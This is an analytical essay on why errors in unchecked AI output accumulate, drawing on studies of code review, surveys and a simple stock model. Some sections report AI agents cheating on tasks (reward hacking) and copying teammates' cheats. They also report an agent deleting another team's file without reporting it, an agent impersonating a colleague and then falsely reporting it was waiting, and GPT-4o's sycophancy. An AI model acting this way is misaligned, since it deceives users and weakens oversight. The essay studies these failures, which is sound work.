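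Le and Kunz (2026) studied this problem in six experiments with 1,370 participants. They define "AI complacency" as an employee's tendency to deliberately leave AI output unchecked, even when it contains systematic errors, which they attribute to a lack of accountability. This is probably the research on service workers that Axios mentioned. If they are right, some users who seem unable to notice errors have chosen not to check for them.

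Making someone accountable for the result has the opposite effect, but it adds work. A software engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". The engineer also found that AI had made the work harder, partly because being able to do more brought pressure to do more.

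How a company describes its AI may also affect who feels responsible. Fortune (2026) describes a BCG study of more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals, who assessed a document containing several errors. Some believed a person had written it, some an AI tool, and some a named AI "employee". Those who thought it came from the AI employee found fewer errors and felt less accountable. Every group assessed the same document, so its difficulty and number of errors cannot explain the difference.

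When someone skips a check, the loss can fall on people far removed from them. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) gives the example of Deloitte Australia, which apologised for multiple AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report for the federal government. Deloitte's reputation suffered too, but whoever was finishing a chapter may not have been thinking about that.

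### A company with twice as many pull requests

In a software company, reviewers are supposed to catch what the author of a change misses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a mid-sized company after its chief technology officer told engineers, in June 2025, to double their productivity with AI within a year. The officer chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

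The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of all pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5. They also found little sign that people had gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, but it would have shrunk if developers had been splitting their work into smaller pieces to raise the count.

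Spending on Claude Code, one of the tools, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to roughly $19 per pull request, still far less than an engineer's time would usually cost.

Reviewing didn't speed up in the same way. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from 19% to 84%. The table turns these percentages into rough counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

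| What human reviewers did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 100 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say, but this pattern suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of time for close reading and approved the rest more quickly.

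Reviewers don't seem to have treated AI-written changes more leniently than others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-labeled changes were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging or closing. The thinner review affected the company's work in general. Overall waiting times recovered because fewer changes received written comments. Among pull requests that did receive them, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

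Open-source projects show a less uniform change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects by AI developers and found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI pull requests, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A few people who submit a lot of AI-written code therefore seem to account for much of the unreviewed work, and their work already got less review than most before agents arrived.

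### What a steady revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning that they undid an earlier one, fell slightly across the company and did not rise among developers who adopted AI. If weaker review had let much more bad code through, the company should have had to revert more of it, so this is good evidence against a collapse in quality. A change that stopped customers from logging in, for example, would probably be reverted within hours, whether or not anyone had reviewed it properly.

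Before reverting a change, however, somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to that change, and decide to undo the change rather than repair it. A silent defect may never be noticed, and people may not revert a feature that runs perfectly but does something slightly different from what the customer wanted. If a company produces more silent defects but notices a smaller share of them, its revert rate can stay level, much as complaints about a coding agent can fall when developers check less.

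The share of AI-authored pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, and the records end in April 2026, so a lot of the code was only a few months old by then. The revert rate also doesn't distinguish code written by people from code written by AI.

The evidence on bug fixes is more ambiguous. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes could have been for old bugs that developers finally had time for, or for new ones in AI-written code. Some of the increase may not be real, because AI tools write more regular titles, which makes bug fixes easier to identify. In the week after an AI-authored change, developers were more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same project, but their chance of opening a new feature rose by about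 as much, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than having an unusual amount to repair.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. They regard the productivity gain as an upper bound, because few companies offer such favourable conditions.

The company's choice may have been reasonable under the rule for single outputs. An AI reviewer costs little and might catch many defects, and a human check of a minor change may not be worth the delay. But the company's main measure of success, merged pull requests, could not show whether the choice was right, because it counted a pull request with a silent defect the same as one without.

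AI reviewers also produce output that somebody has to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. The study found no evidence that AI review solves the problem of volume. Its survey and interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to read.

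### More code than releases

Where people still handle some stages, extra code may pile up before those stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows their estimates of the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

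| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simple version, which gives the two equal weight, shows what this implies. If X is the amount of code, H is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1, then finished output is

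Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Y starts at 1. Doubling the code without adding human effort raises Y to 1.21, and an unlimited supply of code raises it to only 1.26. Once code is plentiful, raising Y much further requires more human effort or a way to need less of it.

Review is one of the human stages, but people also have to decide what to build and when to release it. The study didn't measure how long anyone spent checking, so it supports the idea of a human bottleneck but doesn't show that checking is the main one. Many of the extra lines may have been experiments that nobody meant to release. Public code on GitHub also leaves out much of the software companies write for themselves.

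More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software, either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps grew in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

### Checking as tiring work

The rule assumes that every check takes the same effort, but a person's tenth check of the day may take more than the first. CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, a review of a conference paper by Fan, Liu and colleagues, describes an experiment on this with 60 people and three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI to using the same model through suggestions in the code, a chat window, or structured prompts.

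AI helped people work faster and write correct code more often, and it lowered their workload. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and an index of checking effort statistically accounted for part of the increase. The index combined failures, pauses, rewriting, switching between activities and the time before the code first ran. People also pause and fail when a task is hard, so the index measures checking imperfectly. The experiment consisted mostly of one session, which is too short to show whether people get used to the work.

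AI increased workload in another experiment, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), which had developers read and understand existing code. Workload rose for code of every size and for developers at every level of experience. The paper attributes the increase to developers having to compare the AI's account with their own understanding, in addition to understanding the code. The two results are compatible if AI reduces workload mainly by doing the writing, since the developers in this experiment were only reading.

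Tiredness gives people a reason to skip checking that is unrelated to the output. Checking takes more effort late in a long session, but a gap between the output and what the user meant is just as likely and just as harmful as it was earlier.

### What people say about their own checking

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans. The survey asked AI users an open question about whether they checked the results. Of the 890 who gave usable answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

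Many of the reasons people gave fit the decision rule. Some checked because the topic was important or a mistake would embarrass them in front of a client. Others used AI only for entertainment, or had found it reliable and gradually stopped checking. One person objected to the extra time: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), a smaller survey conducted mostly in Germany and Switzerland, found that some people deliberately adjusted their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". Only 11% described doing this, though others may do it without mentioning it.

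Another 11% of the answers in the American survey came from people who checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This habit saves a lot of effort and catches obvious mistakes, but Kelley and colleagues point out that it fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to detect. The tenant's summary gave no cause for suspicion, so someone with this habit would have signed the lease.

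Employees in a much larger survey seem to have been less careful. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which helped pay for the research. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. According to the University of Melbourne, 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

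The 66% probably includes people who had done this only rarely. The report gives a comparable figure of 76% for students, made up of 27% who had done it rarely and 49% who had done it sometimes or more often. A person who checks most things but once pasted in an unread paragraph would count towards both Kelley's 75% and Gillespie's 66%, so the two surveys hardly conflict.

Gillespie and colleagues also found that employees who trusted AI more tended to examine its output less critically, while those who knew more about AI tended to examine it more critically. Employees with AI training were more likely to say they evaluated output critically most or all of the time (53% compared with 40%). But they were also more likely to admit to careless or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%), even after the researchers accounted for how often employees used AI. Trained employees may check selectively,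 or training may make people more willing to recognise their own lapses.

Both surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and "checking" can mean anything from a glance to an hour in a library. Only a quarter of the answers to Kelley and colleagues mentioned comparing the output with another source, though respondents weren't asked to list all their methods. The surveys also can't show how often checks succeed. Most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* would presumably have said in a survey that they checked, but they recognised fewer than half of the silent defects.

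## Why unnoticed departures accumulate and noticed ones are repaired

People usually stop checking an output once they accept it, but they may keep using it for months. For example, a billing function keeps producing totals, and a tenant keeps a lease summary in case a question comes up. People will have fixed most of the departures they noticed at the start, but any they missed are still in the output.

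The argument that unnoticed gaps accumulate has four premises:

1. People repair a gap only after somebody notices it.
2. A gap that nobody notices stays in place for as long as people use the output.
3. People and AI agents build later work on outputs that contain such gaps.
4. AI developers learn about gaps mostly from what users report, so they tend to fix the kinds that users notice.

The first two premises are close to true by definition, with a few exceptions. For example, a programmer may delete a faulty function for an unrelated reason and remove the fault without knowing about it. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also sometimes recognised a defect but failed to fix it. The last two premises are claims about how people, agents and companies behave, so they need evidence.

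### A model of the missed gaps

Call the number of missed gaps still in place the stock. From one week to the next, it changes like this:

stock next week = stock × (1 − r) + newly missed gaps

Here r is the share of the stock that people discover each week, for instance because a customer complains or somebody rereads an old document.

Suppose an organisation accepts 1,000 AI outputs a week and 50 of them contain an intent gap. People notice 30 of these and fix them within the week, but miss the other 20. Suppose also that r, the share of missed gaps that come to light each week, is 2% on average. The stock of missed gaps is 20 after the first week. In the second week, 0.4 of those come to light on average and people miss 20 more, so the stock rises to 39.6.

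| Time since the start | Noticed gaps still open | Missed gaps still in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | about 30 | 20 |
| 13 weeks | about 30 | 231 |
| 26 weeks | about 30 | 409 |
| 1 year | about 30 | 650 |
| 2 years | about 30 | 878 |
| Eventually | about 30 | 1,000 |

The stock of missed gaps levels off at 1,000 because 2% of them, or 20, then come to light each week, which equals the number people newly miss. In general, the stock levels off at the number of newly missed gaps per week divided by r, the share of the stock that comes to light each week.

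People in this organisation are fairly good at checking. Over a year they notice 1,560 gaps straight away and miss 1,040, 390 of which come to light before the year ends. But about 96% of the gaps left at the end of the year are unnoticed, because a noticed gap lasts a week and a missed one lasts about 50 weeks on average. Even if missed gaps lasted only two weeks, they would outnumber the noticed ones left at the end of the year.

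This arithmetic can't show whether 50 gaps a week or an r of 2% is realistic, or whether the 650 missed gaps do any harm.

### How often current models leave a gap

In the example, 5% of outputs have a gap. Logs don't show the true rate, but two recent tests give a rough idea of how often current models go wrong.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by finding a way to pass the check without doing what the task was for. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The Claude figures come from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and the last two rows from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Both articles report on the same test.

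| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The person who made the request would see the free space they wanted, and the other team would find out about the deletion later.

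The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so these rates don't apply to every request. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's reply that agents meet such opportunities many times a day in ordinary work. The figures are also imprecise. According to Faisal, the testers repeated each variant only five times, and the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is real, but a buyer has little reason to rely on the difference between 1% and 4%.

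*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and counted a success only if a model was right every time over four tries. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Someone who asks once will therefore usually get a right answer, but a company that repeatedly runs the same kind of question should expect a mistake within four tries on about one kind in seven.

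Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so easy questions in general would produce fewer errors. Most of the remaining errors should also be easy to notice, because 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, and anyone who looked at the mugs could count them. But people would miss these errors if software sorted thousands of photographs overnight and nobody looked at them.

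Neither test measures how often AI output departs from what users meant in everyday use, but they suggest that 5% is a reasonable figure for an example. The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment also failed about 5% of isolated programming requests, and a considerably higher share when each request built on earlier work.

### How long flaws stay in code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) provides a rough check on r. It tracked 464,900 issues that AI-written changes had introduced into real code projects and found 105,364 of them (22.7%) still present in the latest version, including some that were more than nine months old.

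The weekly rate at which issues disappear depends on when they arrived. If they arrived evenly over one year, about 8% of the remaining issues must have disappeared each week to leave 22.7% at the end. If they arrived evenly over two years, the rate is about 4%. At these rates, rather than the 2% in the example, 20 newly missed gaps a week would make the number of missed gaps level off at 250 or 500 instead of 1,000. That is still many times the 30 noticed gaps open at any moment.

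These issues are only a loose stand-in for unnoticed departures. Most were probably "code smells", signs of clumsy structure that make code harder to maintain but may not affect what it does. Some issues may have disappeared because somebody rewrote the surrounding code without noticing them. AI-written changes also removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 compared with 432,748), but they added more correctness and security issues than they removed. Correctness and security issues are much more likely to be departures from what somebody meant.

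Using a single value of r also ignores that some gaps are harder to find than others. Suppose that half of the 20 gaps missed each week are easy to find later, with an r of 10%, and the other half are hard to find, with an r of 0.5%. The easy ones level off at 100 within the year. The hard ones reach about 460 after a year and eventually 2,000. An organisation that judged by how quickly the first gaps were found would be far too optimistic about the rest, because hard-to-find gaps come to make up most of the stock.

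### Later work built on an early error

An unnoticed gap does more damage if people or agents build on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced this in 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. The error that led to the failure occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared much later.

In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information or plan the agents were working from.

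One of their examples, from an earlier collection, involves an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. Each report was reasonable given the belief that Alex had received the question.

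All 95 runs had failed, so they can't show how often an early error leads to failure. An AI model, Claude, also did the labelling. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of these Claude placed the origin of the failure earlier. It may have traced the problem further back, or it may have been too likely to label an early step as the origin.

Flaws can also spread by imitation. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, agents wrote insecure code much more often when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested imitation within teams in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated too. The habit carried over to a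 new problem with no submissions yet, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen a cheat succeed and 32% among those whose earlier record had been blank.

Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated even when an AI reviewer had already rejected the cheat, and in a separate comparison most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected". Of Vaid's results, these fit least well with the claim that noticed gaps get repaired. Rejecting a bad submission keeps it out of the finished work, but other agents may still copy it if it stays in the shared record. A team that finds a flaw may therefore need to remove it from wherever agents look for examples.

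Copying is easy to add to the model. Let b be the number of new missed gaps that each existing one produces per week:

stock next week = stock × (1 − r + b) + newly missed gaps

With r at 2% and b at 1%, the stock reaches about 810 after a year and levels off at 2,000, twice the level without copying. If b were as large as r, the stock would never level off. None of these studies measures b, and Vaid's agents worked in conditions that made copying easy, so the size of this effect in ordinary projects is unclear.

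### User ratings as a filtered signal

AI developers can fix a kind of gap for everyone by changing the model, but first they have to find out about it. They can learn about gaps from user ratings, but these mostly reflect what users noticed. Suppose all the people in the example rated every output. They would give a thumbs-down to the 30 flawed outputs they recognised and a thumbs-up to the other 970, including the 20 whose flaws they missed. Training a model on those ratings would teach it to avoid the gaps people notice, but would also slightly reward it for the gaps they miss.

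In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept this behaviour in check, and that the ratings probably contributed because they can favour agreeable answers.

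The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the term for this kind of excessive agreement. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

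A person who asks whether a business plan is sound presumably wants to know about its flaws. If the chatbot praises the plan instead, the answer has an intent gap, but the person may enjoy it and rate it highly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research which found that, in real Claude conversations, users gave favourable ratings to exchanges that had left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. They warn of a feedback loop in which people who have become worse at overseeing AI provide the feedback that trains it.

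OpenAI's case only partly supports the idea of such a loop. User ratings were part of the cause, but the update combined several changes, so nobody can say how much the ratings mattered. OpenAI also discovered the problem quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It began restoring the old version on Monday.

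The episode suggests that the timing of feedback matters. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The tenant might give the lease summary a thumbs-up on the day but rate it very differently eight months later, after paying the exit penalty.

### The same gap for many users

When many people work independently, their mistakes often differ, which helps others to correct them. Say a landlord uses the same lease for 1,000 flats, and clause 19 sets an exit penalty. If every tenant reads the lease and one in twenty overlooks that clause, 950 tenants know about the penalty and any of them could tell a neighbour. If all 1,000 ask the same chatbot for a summary and it always leaves out clause 19, no summary mentions the penalty. Tenants who compared their summaries would find no disagreement,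 and might conclude that nothing was missing.

A chatbot's mistakes can accumulate even if it makes no more of them than people do. Suppose both miss one clause in twenty across many leases. The chatbot's mistakes would fall on the same clauses for everyone, so they would not cancel out as people's scattered mistakes do.

Real models fall between these extremes because they don't give everyone the same answer. Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models got at least one right answer in four tries on every family of questions. Many of their errors were therefore inconsistent, and a user who asked again could have seen a different answer. Other errors are shared across models. Several models from different companies failed the question about the mugs, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet shared many errors in Shi and colleagues' research, so a second opinion from another AI is less independent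 than it seems.

Sharing a model can also speed up repair. The GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days, and the problem was soon obvious because it affected so many conversations at once. One company could undo the update for everyone, whereas no single fix could correct 1,000 tenants who each misread a lease in their own way. Restoring the old model prevents new departures caused by the update, but it doesn't change the answers people have already saved or acted on.

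### The estimate of 26 million failures a day

In their study of failed chatbot conversations, Potts and Sudhof write that ChatGPT would still produce 26 million failures a day even if its failure rate fell to 1%. This is 1% of the 2.6 billion messages that ChatGPT handled daily in June 2025.

The calculation mixes two units. Their failure rates are shares of conversations, and a conversation can contain many messages. In their own sample, 63.5% of conversations had one user message and the rest had at least two, so the average was at least

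0.635 × 1 + 0.365 × 2 = 1.365 messages per conversation

Dividing 2.6 billion by 1.365 gives about 1.9 billion conversations a day, and 1% of those is 19 million. This is an upper limit if ChatGPT's users behave like those in the sample, because many conversations have more than two messages. If conversations averaged three messages, the figure would be just under 9 million. If the 2.6 billion included ChatGPT's replies as well as users' messages, these estimates would halve.

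There are also reasons to think the number is larger. The message count had grown almost sixfold in the year to June 2025 and is now well out of date. The 1% failure rate was hypothetical and deliberately low. In the revised version of their study, newer models failed on less than 10% of requests, so the actual rate could be several times higher than 1%. Millions of failures a day is therefore believable, but 26 million is not a measured figure.

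Even an accurate figure would count how many failures occur each day, not how many remain in place. Failures accumulate only if they go unnoticed and somebody keeps using the results, for example in a program, a report or a decision about a lease. A failed joke is over when the user closes the chat. The 78% of failures that drew no complaint also include an unknown number that users noticed.

### Whether missed gaps do much harm

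An unnoticed departure may not matter. For example, if a summary changes "was associated with" to "is associated with", correcting it would usually be a waste of time.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection of complaints about AI agents, contains 3,607 incidents that users reported on programming sites and forums. An AI model rated how serious each one was, so the collection gives some idea of how harm varies.

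| Harm | Share of reported incidents | Same share of 650 missed gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 40.7% | 265 |
| Minor, with a recoverable loss | 38.1% | 248 |
| Significant, with a real cost to recover | 17.1% | 111 |
| Severe, irreversible or critical | 3.4% | 22 |

The last column is illustrative and probably makes the harm look worse than it is. People are more likely to notice and report an agent that deleted their files than one that chose an odd file name, and the site hasn't verified the reports. In Tang and colleagues' larger set of coding sessions, about nine in ten complaints involved nothing worse than extra effort or lost trust. The typical unnoticed departure is probably harmless or nearly so, and a small minority will cause most of the damage.

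Many harmful gaps become obvious on their own, which may be part of the reason the revert rate stayed steady at the company that doubled its code output. In the model, this means r is much higher for such gaps than for trivial ones, so the stock should contain fewer of them than the table suggests.

But some harmful gaps stay hidden because each loss is small or falls on someone who can't trace it. Suppose the billing function that ignores refunds handles 50 refunds a week of 10 pounds each. The club's members together lose 26,000 pounds a year, though few individuals lose enough to study their bill. Security holes can also stay hidden until someone exploits them. People also discover some gaps too late to repair them. The tenant, for example, will notice clause 19 only when the landlord asks for three months' rent.

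### Better models and automatic checks

There is strong current evidence that better models reduce the number of new gaps. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google reports in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models made significant progress on the exam's simple questions within six months.

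But the stock depends on more than the rate of gaps. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two of the original assumptions at a time.

| Change | Newly missed per week | r | Stock after a year | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2% | 650 | 1,000 |
| Half as many gaps per output | 10 | 2% | 325 | 500 |
| Half as many gaps per output, three times as many outputs | 30 | 2% | 975 | 1,500 |
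| Half as many gaps per output, catch rate falls from 60% to 20% | 20 | 2% | 650 | 1,000 |
| Twice as many missed gaps come to light each week | 20 | 4% | 440 | 500 |

If people respond to a better model by producing much more with it, or by checking less, the total number of unnoticed departures may not fall. Neither response is necessarily a mistake. An organisation that gets three times as many useful outputs may be happy to accept 50% more unnoticed departures, since there would still be fewer per output.

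Models may also become more capable without getting better at identifying the user's purpose. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that most of the feedback on it has been negative. This is one reviewer's reading of users' reactions shortly after release. The same model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, which is compatible with this account because an agent can attempt the wrong task without cheating. The complaints also show that users noticed this problem, so much of it would not add to the departures that go unnoticed.

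Automatic checks on new outputs can catch gaps before people accept them, which lowers the number newly missed. Checks on old outputs raise r. Wang and colleagues judged that fairly simple controls could have addressed most of the failures they studied. Examples include an independent AI that reads the contradicting evidence nobody used, or a rule requiring an agent to check its beliefs against the actual files and accounts. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

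An organisation that searches its old outputs only once benefits temporarily. If a check after one year finds half of the 650 missed gaps, 325 remain. If nothing else changes, the total rises to about 760 a year later, compared with 878 if nobody had run the check. Running the same check every week would help more, because it would find half of the new gaps as they arrived. The other half would keep accumulating until someone checked in a different way.
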